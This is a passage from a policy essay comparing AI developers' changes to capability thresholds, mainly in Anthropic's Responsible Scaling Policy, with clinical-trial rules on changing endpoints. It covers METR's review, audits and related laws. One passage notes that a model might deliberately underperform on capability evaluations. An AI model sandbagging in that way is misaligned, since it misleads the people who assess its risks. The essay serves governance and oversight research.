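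The first of several reasons Anthropic gave in its announcement was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended.

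Anthropic also thought governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that it could not meet the highest security standards alone. A report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its future safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

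In the policy, Anthropic gives competition as its main reason for the change. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it was changing the rule in anticipation.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it at length in a blog post. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledged that the biggest change was moving away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. He stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and thought sufficient regulation unlikely. Williams and Freund also write that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause.

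Critics replied that the commitment had been stronger than the company now suggested, and that Anthropic had let people believe it was binding. The text partly supports them, since it says explicitly that the company "will pause training". But a footnote made the commitment conditional. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act. A reader who missed the footnote could easily have thought the commitment was firmer than it was.

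Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the update but came to view it more favourably. They worried most that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, whereas a report in which a company admits to high risk but justifies a release would attract far less attention. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting duties. They argued that if competition was the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

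However, they thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company would not keep. If Anthropic had kept the old rule and used its escape clause, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Version 3.0 kept the existing ASL-3 protections and added Risk Reports, published every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Their remaining complaint was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

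Competition is a reason to change what happens when a model crosses a threshold, but it does not explain changing the threshold itself. Anthropic could have kept AI R&D-4 as a threshold to report on while dropping the duties attached to it. In its announcement, Anthropic gave no separate reason for removing the threshold, though its general complaint about ambiguity could explain the removal. That complaint came from Anthropic's testing of its own models, so on Evans's first question the change is more like ISCHEMIA's than ACTT-1's. Unlike the ISCHEMIA investigators, however, Anthropic had not written a contingency plan beforehand.

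### Three more revisions by July

Five weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) reworded the surviving research threshold. Readers had pointed out that "two years of progress in one" could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI improves. Anthropic chose the second, which is harder to reach because doubling the effort does not necessarily double the progress. In Anthropic's example, AI that would normally advance ninefold in a year would advance 81-fold at the doubled rate.

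On its website, Anthropic described the update as minor and said it did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's change log, it also called the changes mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold. The log is more accurate. The update replaced the fixed 2018–2024 baseline with the rate of progress the company would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research, a rate nobody can observe. It also required automation to be a plausible cause of much of the speed-up. But the company could now also declare the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

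Version 3.3, of 26 May, rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old test was whether a model could "significantly help" a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. The new test is whether it can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. This loosened the definition, because replacing a specialist is harder than giving significant help. The revision also tightened the definition by including weapons with the potential for consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19, where previously the consequences had to go far beyond them. Outsiders cannot easily tell which change matters more. Anthropic gave only a brief reason for the revision, which was to "better track the threat model of concern".

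The July revision is easier to classify because it made the research threshold harder to meet. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), progress must be double the rate expected without AI's help and also double the fastest rate the company has observed without that help over at least three generations of models. Continuing the trend must also be "likely" to bring still greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could". Anything that satisfies the new wording would also have satisfied the old, but not vice versa.

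Anthropic explained this change more fully than the one in May. Discussion had raised the question of whether the threshold would count as crossed if progress were steady or slowing, but much faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided it would not, because other factors might keep offsetting AI's contribution. The threshold was meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

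This reason is coherent, and a scientist with no stake in the outcome might have accepted it. But the people who made the change could see the company's own data on its rate of progress, so a trial statistician would not call the decision blinded. The change also took effect a week before 15 July, the date as of which Anthropic would assess its models in its next Risk Report. Anthropic disclosed the revision twice, in the policy's log and in its *Risk Report* (2026), which has separate sections on the new research and weapons thresholds. Under CONSORT, a trial report whose outcomes had changed should include much the same disclosure.

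### The threshold is met in November

When the Risk Report appeared in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products.

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic later gave METR a private version of the August report and a large amount of unpublished data.

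In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) gives the figures behind the disagreement. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated from the private version that the factor was 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

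A gap of 0.03 means little when the measurement is so uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR separately estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

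The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether the threshold has been met. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025. If so, the 2025 pace may count as the fastest rate achieved without AI's help, and the July wording would require progress to double from there, which is a higher bar than doubling the slower average of 2018–2024.

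Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the gaps were, which makes the review much more useful than Anthropic's word alone, but readers have to trust METR's reading of data they cannot see.

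Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met, and it did so in a document for investors. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner compared successive versions of its prospectus:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past.
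- On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace of progress and by "what we expect from future models".

The last version also dropped a sentence saying that the company had designated none of its current models as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A document about Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest model, was dated the day before and said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

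The two statements are compatible, because the policy allows Anthropic to declare the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling. Allowing for expectations makes sense because test scores show faster progress only after the research that produced it, so a rule based on observation alone would always be triggered late. But an expectation is hard to audit. Zinner notes that the company does not say in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

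It is also unclear which obligations the declaration triggers. Version 3.4 requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. It also commits Anthropic to delaying development if it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors. In November, the company said it had met the threshold because of a trend, and explicitly not because of any current model. It is open to interpretation whether that makes any model highly capable, and Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

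The planned response consists mostly of projects already under way. In one, Anthropic was to build an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished this on 6 October, ahead of its January 2027 target. Under version 2.2, by contrast, a model that reached the higher research level would have needed security against theft by states. In version 3.4, Anthropic still recommends such security to the industry but does not promise to achieve it alone.

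The events of November give some support to both sides of the argument over version 3.0. Anthropic declared that it had met its most serious threshold, and it might have been slower to do so if the declaration had forced a pause. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits that he was wrong to be sceptical of the Risk Reports, because they reveal a lot that the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. But the declaration was easy to make partly because it required Anthropic to do so little.

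### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of ability: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced it with a second version that no longer tracked persuasion, which the company said it would handle through its rules for models and users. The new version also replaced the autonomy category with a narrower one for AI that improves itself, and cut the number of risk levels from four to two, High and Critical.

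A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Because this baseline is in the past, later events cannot change it. Anthropic also used a past baseline until April 2026.

OpenAI's 2025 version also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

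Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The September revision added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Five months earlier, OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, a closely related risk. Both companies could read the same published research, so it was evidently compatible with either decision.

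### Laws on changing a framework

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made some of these documents compulsory. A large developer of frontier models must publish a framework, review it at least once a year and follow it. If the developer materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it carries out the framework. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

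New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, likewise required developers to review the document every year and to publish the revised version after a material change. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give each update to their framework a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed. They must also send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update.

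None of these rules requires a developer to get permission for a new threshold. They resemble trial registration and CONSORT more than the European procedure for substantial modifications, which makes the sponsor wait for an answer. California lets a developer explain a change up to a month after making it.

The duties may also not cover Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that most people read. Anthropic describes this policy as voluntary and, according to Williams and Freund, meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic could therefore change a threshold in the voluntary policy without necessarily triggering the duties that apply to changes in the legal framework.

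### Outside records of changes

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, runs a public tracker of changes to AI companies' safety policies, including changes the companies did not announce. The tracker serves roughly the same purpose for these policies as the ClinicalTrials.gov archive does for trials, but no law requires developers to give it information.

Independent comparison of policy versions is useful even when a company keeps its own change log. Williams and Freund traced the escape clause in Anthropic's policy back to the first version, which let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the clause to cover any competitor that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, if this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's log for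 that version lists what the company calls the most notable changes, including details such as the new interval between tests, but omits the change to the escape clause.

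## Where a capability threshold differs from a trial endpoint

Writers who compare AI with medicine have mostly asked whether a model should need approval before release, as a drug does. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) studies how the FDA oversees its riskiest class of medical devices and recommends a similar approval gate for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) also argues for approval. The AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024), a memo on a discussion among experts, calls the idea "a blunt metaphor" and discusses which FDA methods suit which stages of AI development. In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, a physician who has worked in clinical trials compares the two industries' procedures.

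These works are mainly about approving products, so applying the comparison to threshold changes takes further argument. The numerical examples of movable thresholds are invented, as is the asthma trial. Seven differences could undermine the comparison, some more seriously than others.

### A missed danger is the costlier error

Researchers use a trial endpoint to answer a question, such as whether a drug works, and medicine's rules on endpoints mainly guard against false positives. A capability threshold triggers a duty to add safeguards. If a developer wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, it may release a dangerous model without those safeguards. The harmful error is therefore a false negative, which medicine's calculations of the false positive rate do not measure.

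Suppose a developer scores its models on a weapons test, and models become dangerous at 60 points. A new model's true ability is 65, but its scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the threshold stays at 60, the developer misses the danger only when the model scores below 60, more than one standard deviation under its true ability, which happens 16% of the time.

Now suppose the developer looks at the score first. Whenever the score is between 60 and 70, the developer finds a reason to raise the line to 70. The model then has to score above 70 to trigger safeguards, so the developer misses it 84% of the time. If the developer raises the line in only half of those cases, it misses the model 50% of the time.

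| What the developer does | Misses a dangerous model (true ability 65) | Raises a false alarm about a safe model (true ability 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the line at 60 | 16% | 16% |
| Raises it to 70 in half of the cases where the score is between 60 and 70 | 50% | 8% |
| Raises it to 70 in all of those cases | 84% | 0.1% |

An auditor who counted only false alarms would think the developer was improving its test. Better measurement would not help either if the developer always raised the line. Averaging four independent runs would halve chance variation, and the developer would then miss the dangerous model only 2% of the time with a fixed line, but 98% of the time with a line it always raised, because the average would almost never exceed 70.

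Real tests can also consistently understate what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that evaluators may fail to elicit a model's full capabilities, and that a model might deliberately underperform. If either problem lowered the typical score from 65 to 60, even a developer with a fixed threshold would miss the danger half the time.

The example assumes that the danger begins at 60. If new research showed that it began at 70, raising the threshold would be correct, and the old threshold would give a false alarm about this model 84% of the time. The damage comes from letting the score decide when the threshold moves. Evans's test of independence therefore still works, although it prevents the opposite error. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) similarly warns that adjusting a threshold after seeing outcomes introduces selection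 bias, and counts both blocking safe releases and allowing risky ones as errors.

Medicine also has methods for finding rare dangers, though they need a lot of data. The physician's essay applies one of them, the rule of three, to AI. If one team of attackers in 1,000 could get dangerous help from a model, the chance that 3,000 test teams would all fail is 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%. A developer that saw 3,000 failures could be 95% confident that fewer than one team in 1,000 would succeed. If only ten teams tried and all failed, the true success rate could be as high as one in four.

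The essay estimates that 3,000 attempts by teams that could each spend about $1 million would cost $3 billion, roughly a hundred times as much as a large drug trial. Testing against amateurs is much cheaper. Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a model, has had more than a million sessions.

The essay concedes that drug trials look for harm to the people who take the drug, not for ways someone could use it against others, and that no sample size would remove this limit. Attackers search for whatever the testers overlooked, so the 95% figure would mean little unless the test teams were as capable and persistent as real attackers.

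### Developers see their own models

The asthma company waits a year without knowing which patients are doing better. An AI developer's engineers check a model's scores during training, talk to it and soon use it in their own work. Anyone who uses the model learns something about its abilities, and there are usually no group labels to hide, except in studies that compare people working with and without a model.

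Setting a threshold early can replace some of the protection that blinding gives. Barnett and Thiergart observe that developers don't know what a system can do until they test it, and that testing doesn't always reveal it. A developer that fixes its threshold before training a model is a little like the Post-CABG investigators, who defined their endpoint before the second set of X-rays existed.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, requires a developer's report to state, at a minimum, which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the report must also say whether the developer registered those interpretations beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. One stated purpose is to prevent "goal-post shifting". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) likewise recommends that developers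 register their decision criteria before they decide on a release. That deadline is rather late, because the developer may already have seen most of the results by then.

One weakness of early registration is that a new model usually resembles the last one, so a developer can often guess roughly how it will score. Anthropic, for example, could tell without data from its next model that its lower research threshold would be increasingly hard to rule out.

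The other weakness is that a developer can rehearse its tests before registering them. No drug company could secretly run a 1,200-patient trial, see the result and then register its plan, but a developer can run many of its tests in an afternoon. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that registration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar, because cost no longer limits how many analyses a researcher can try. It is responding to critics who think such cheap experiments make registration pointless. This is a persuasive case for registration, but a registration date cannot show whether anyone rehearsed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies keep some test questions under controlled access. A developer could still practise on similar questions, but not on the controlled ones.

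Outsiders can be blinded even if developers cannot. A biologist grading plans for an experiment doesn't need to know whether a model helped write them, and a committee that has seen no results from a new model could judge whether a proposed rewording of a threshold makes sense. The developer's staff will still know more than a blinded trial sponsor should.

### A threshold outlasts each model

A trial endpoint has to last only until the trial ends, whereas a capability threshold applies to one model after another, while researchers learn more about the dangers and the tests become too easy. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often lasts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks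 as developers adjust their systems. On this view, freezing a threshold would only preserve its mistakes, and a long record of revisions may be a sign of learning.

Medical regulators already deal with software that changes after approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes how a developer of a high-risk medical program can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. Once the FDA agrees to the plan, the developer can make the changes it covers without seeking approval again, though a new use still needs new approval. ISCHEMIA's contingency clause and the draft guideline on adaptive trials also rely on agreeing on the kinds of change before anyone knows which will be needed.

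Medicine also changes its tests from one product to the next in response to outside evidence. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of the FDA's database of medical device incidents. Reports of devices failing because of patients' race led to new guidelines on who should take part in trials of such devices.

An AI developer could therefore treat each model as a separate trial, fixing the threshold from before training until the release decision and changing it only for the next model. This would prevent the kind of switch in the worked example, but not a slower one. Suppose the first model scores below its threshold, each later model scores five points higher than the last, and the developer raises the threshold by five points between models. No model ever crosses its threshold, even though the developer sets each one before testing. Trials don't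 drift this way because one trial's endpoint doesn't carry over to the next. To detect the drift, someone has to compare each new model's score with the old thresholds as well as the current one.

### Nobody has to approve the threshold

A drug company must eventually get a regulator's approval, whereas most AI developers write and judge their own thresholds. The AI Now Institute attributes the FDA's power to its control over market entry and found no equivalent in AI. Doctors and insurers provide a second check by refusing to recommend or pay for drugs they find unconvincing.

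The difference in who approves the standard is large, but it comes from law rather than from the nature of AI. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's account of high-risk devices, the FDA approves a study's endpoints as well as the finished product, and the developer has to supply the proof. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 specialists, who generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone and that outsiders should be able to verify them. Fewer than half of the 379 people invited took part, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

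US policy on approving AI models changed several times in 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the government was considering allowing the release of advanced models only after developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug". President Trump signed a milder order, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron (2026), *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the review is voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a launch. In July, the White House's outgoing AI adviser ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026)).

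Pressure for a stronger system has continued. In October, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for an approval process modelled on the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. They say the act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, so the voluntary reviews may matter more than the order suggests.

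Opponents of approval argue that delay does harm. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after Europe did, and for high blood pressure only ten years after that. It cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. It also argues that approval favours large companies, which can afford the lawyers, and the Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that high costs could reduce the number of developers. These are serious objections to approving every model, but they apply less to approving changes in a threshold, because a developer could keep releasing models under the old threshold while it waited, just as a European trial sponsor follows its existing protocol.

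Even if a legislature created an AI regulator, the FDA's approach would still be hard to apply to general models. The AI Now Institute thinks it suits particular applications better, because nobody can list all the harms a general model might cause. The institute suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide. Capability thresholds partly avoid the problem of listing every harm by covering only a few severe ones.

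Requiring approval before sale would also miss models that a company uses only internally, which matter most for automated research. Drug law is a better precedent here than the usual comparison suggests, because a company needs permission to test a drug on people long before it can sell it.

### Rivals affect what a threshold costs

The value of an AI safeguard depends partly on what other companies sell, unlike the effectiveness of the asthma tablet. If a competitor already offers a model that helps people make weapons, a developer that withholds a similar model loses customers and may prevent little harm. Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it dropped its commitment to pause. A drug company that chooses a demanding endpoint can also fall behind its competitors, but its trial still gives patients reliable information about the drug.

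A common rule would remove much of the disadvantage. Leading medical journals did this when they jointly required trial registration, because every company that wanted to publish in them had to reveal its plans. A law on AI thresholds could do the same for developers in one country.

A common rule works less well across borders for AI models than for drugs. The FDA can protect American patients from a poorly tested foreign drug by keeping it off the American market, but if a model released abroad helps someone create a dangerous virus, no regulator can keep the virus out. This part of the difference is inherent in AI, and only cooperation between governments would reduce it.

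Competition does not justify an improvised change, because a developer can plan its response beforehand. It can state what a rival would have to do, what evidence would establish it, and which safeguards it would then relax, much as ISCHEMIA's investigators planned for a low event rate. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies have included such clauses. The trigger would then be a fact about a rival's model, which is easier to separate from the developer's own results than an unexplained change in its view of the danger.

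### Some evidence has to stay private

Readers of a trial report can expect to see its main results. An AI developer may have good reasons to withhold the results of a capability evaluation, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone else make it. Published test questions may also end up in training data and make later scores meaningless. Developers may also want to protect commercial secrets, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's findings.

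The public doesn't see all the evidence behind a drug approval either. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the FDA can demand detailed trial data, inspect a company's records and in some cases read internal emails. After approval it releases only a summary, so the public relies on the agency, which has seen the rest. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which independent auditors would examine confidential material and publish their conclusions. Some auditors could read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

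Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and the second gives auditors more access and makes them less dependent on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

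Auditors would need independence as well as access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties to developers and that companies be prevented from shopping for favourable auditors. Handing the task to government would not guarantee openness. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials had not published the voluntary testing framework they finalised in August.

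A developer that keeps its results secret can also still publish its rules. It can disclose the date of a revision, who approved it and which results they had seen without revealing anything useful to an attacker. If part of a threshold is sensitive, the developer can deposit the exact wording with a third party beforehand. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows this for the interpretation of test results.

### Too few developers for audit statistics

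Chen and colleagues had 389 trials to examine, enough to estimate that a third changed a primary outcome, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 38%. The Frontier Model Forum lists frameworks from six companies. If an auditor found that two of the six had loosened a threshold after seeing an unwelcome result, that would also be a third, but as a forecast of what other developers would do, its 95% confidence interval would run from 4% to 78%.

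Counting revisions instead of companies would give a larger sample, but revisions by the same company are not independent because they share authors and motives. Waiting for more data may not help either. Barnett and Thiergart note that there may be few generations of models before one is dangerous, which leaves little opportunity to build a track record. The small sample also prevents good tests of remedies, since even the 13 journals in PRE-REPORT were too few for a precise answer.

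The best reply is that there are few enough frameworks for an auditor to check them all rather than a sample. COMPare had too many trials to keep checking them, but one small team could compare every version of every major framework. Critics can also object to a particular change without knowing how common bad changes are, as they did with ENHANCE's new endpoint. But auditors still cannot say what is normal. Without an average for comparison, they have to judge each revision on its own facts, including when a developer is accused of moving a threshold for convenience.

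### Which differences institutions could remove

Some of the differences would disappear or shrink if legislators, auditors and developers built what medicine already has. Others would remain under any system.

| Difference | What institutions could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A missed danger is the costlier error | Auditors could measure missed dangers as well as false alarms | The error itself, and attackers who try what testers did not |
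| Developers see their own models | Outsiders could hold test questions and review changes without seeing results | Staff who know roughly what the next model will do |
| A threshold governs a series of models | Developers could fix it for each model and agree on a procedure for changing it | The need to revise it, and the risk of slow drift |
| Nobody has to approve the threshold | A law could require approval | The difficulty of listing a general model's harms |
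| Rivals affect the cost | A common rule could bind developers in one country | Competition from countries without the rule |
| Some evidence is private | Auditors could see commercial and security secrets | Details that are too dangerous to publish |
| There are few developers | Auditors could examine every revision | Weak statistics |

The lack of outside approval is currently the difference that most weakens the comparison, and the one a law could most directly remove. The need to revise thresholds is the hardest difference to remove, but medicine has some experience with it. Medicine helps least with attackers who look for what a test missed and with dangerous models released abroad, because its endpoint rules cover neither.

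## Which of medicine's tools carry over

Developers could adopt medicine's record-keeping tools now, because these need only someone willing to keep and publish the record. Medicine's approval rules need an authority that can refuse a change, and the AI field does not yet have one.

### A register with old versions

A trial registry is useful because a government library holds the old entries and sponsors cannot alter them. Anthropic voluntarily keeps the old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online. In version 3.4, it promises to keep the current policy on its website and past copies of its safety roadmap available, but it does not promise to keep past versions of the policy available.

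The main thing missing is an archive that the company doesn't control. The EU's AI Office could run one, since companies that sign the Code of Practice already have to send the office every update. The work would be light, because only eleven companies besides Anthropic have adopted similar frameworks, by Williams and Freund's count.

Entries would also have to be precise enough to compare. SPIRIT calls for four details in trial protocols, and Anthropic's research threshold includes about half of them. The company sets a ratio (double the baseline rate of progress) and a minimum length for the fastest baseline period, but it does not name the index that measures "aggregate capabilities" or say how long the doubled rate has to last.

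A company can also meet the threshold by having models that could replace all its research staff. For its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic tested models on problems that its staff had already solved. Mowshowitz reports that the best internal model diagnosed 62.8% of them, and that Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace the staff. If a register recorded the 85% figure, anyone could see whether a later report used 90% instead.

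The register carries over almost unchanged. If some test details are too dangerous to publish, a third party can hold them.

### Declaring a change beside the results

Under CONSORT's item 10, trial authors report important changes in the same paper as the results, where readers will see them. Anthropic did the equivalent in its August Risk Report, a 186-page document with about two pages on policy changes near the front. The trialists in COMPare's sample were much less open about the outcomes they had added, but one good report from one company is too little evidence for a general comparison.

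Even Anthropic's own rules make the section on threshold changes optional. Version 3.4 requires a Risk Report to cover changes to safeguards and the roadmap, among other things, but not changes to thresholds. Adding them would take one sentence. The requirement should also apply to other documents in which a company announces a result. Anthropic reports results against its thresholds in the system cards it publishes with new models, and in November it reported one in its share prospectus.

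Item 10 also covers unplanned analyses, which is worth copying because a developer can change the index, or the number of attempts a model gets at each test, without changing a threshold's wording. Either change could matter more than new wording in the policy. With these changes covered, the tool carries over without further modification.

### Evans's questions

Evans's three questions are what prompted the change, who decided on it, and whether anyone had reviewed the data. A developer can answer the first two as easily as a drug company can, but its answer to the third would always have to be yes, because its staff test and use their own models.

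It would be more useful to ask which models' results the decision makers had seen, and how close those results came to the old threshold. A board has little to gain from loosening a threshold that its best model is nowhere near, so the change deserves much more suspicion when the model is just short of it. ISCHEMIA is a reason to ask also whether anyone had written down the replacement in advance. A developer could answer all of this in a paragraph, so Evans's questions carry over with one of them rewritten.

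### An amendment record for the research threshold

The record below covers Anthropic's research threshold between versions 3.0 and 3.4 of its policy, using the policies, their change logs and the company's policy page. It applies the European requirements for a protocol change and the statistical guidelines' criterion of who had seen unblinded results.

| Entry | What the documents show | Complete? |
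|---|---|---|
| Versions and dates | 3.0 (24 February 2026) to 3.4 (8 July 2026), with an intermediate wording in 3.1 (2 April) | Yes |
| Old wording | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Yes |
| New wording | Models could replace all research staff at no more than about five times the cost; or the company observes or expects progress at double both the rate it would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help, plausibly because of automation and likely to accelerate further | Yes |
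| Reasons | April: readers found the old wording ambiguous. July: the company had to decide whether fast but steady progress should count | Yes |
| Supporting data | None | No |
| Who proposed and approved it | Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Partly: nothing on the Trust's advice |
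| Date of the decision | Only the date on which each version took effect | No |
| Results the decision makers had seen | No statement | No |
| Consequences for safeguards | The company's planned projects stay the same | Partly: nothing on what a harder threshold delays |
| Consequences for the verdict | No comparison of the same models under both wordings | No |

Anthropic publishes the full text of the change but very little about the decision. The missing entries are the ones a reviewer would most want. Anthropic could publish most of them without helping a competitor or an attacker, since a date is harmless and the company could list the evaluations its board had seen without giving the scores. The Risk Report's section on policy changes would be the natural place for them.

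Some of the record favours Anthropic. Version 3.0 called the definition a "working operationalization", so readers had notice that it might change. Anthropic credits outside readers with spotting the ambiguity that led to the April revision, which is a good answer to Evans's question about what prompted it. The reason for the July change is harder to assess, because Anthropic says only that the issues had "come up in discussion", without saying whose.

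Filling in the form also reveals two consequences that are missing from the change log. The test in version 3.0 was about what a model could do, but in version 3.1 Anthropic made it partly about the pace of progress that the company observes or expects. This change let Anthropic declare the threshold met in November without saying that any current model had met it.

The threshold also decides which models count as "highly capable" under the policy. A threshold that is harder to reach therefore postpones the outside review that Anthropic must arrange when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers such a model, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review of any report. Some of the company's commitments to delay development would also take effect later. A European trial sponsor would have to describe consequences like these in its application.

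### Scoring the same models under both definitions

ISCHEMIA reported results for the old and new endpoints together, while readers of PACE waited five years for the improvement rates as originally defined. A developer can also report results under both the old and new measures if it can still calculate the old one, which is usually easy because the test results already exist.

An invented example shows how much this could reveal. Suppose an index of AI ability rose by an average of 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and by 15 a year in the fastest sustained period without much help from AI. The index is now rising by 26 points a year, mainly because of AI. The company thinks gains have become harder to find, so the index would be rising by 12 points a year without AI's help.

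| Wording | Baseline, points a year | Actual rate divided by baseline | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 10 | 2.6 | Yes |
| 3.1 | 12 | 2.2 | Yes |
| 3.4 | 12 and 15 | 2.2 and 1.7 | No |

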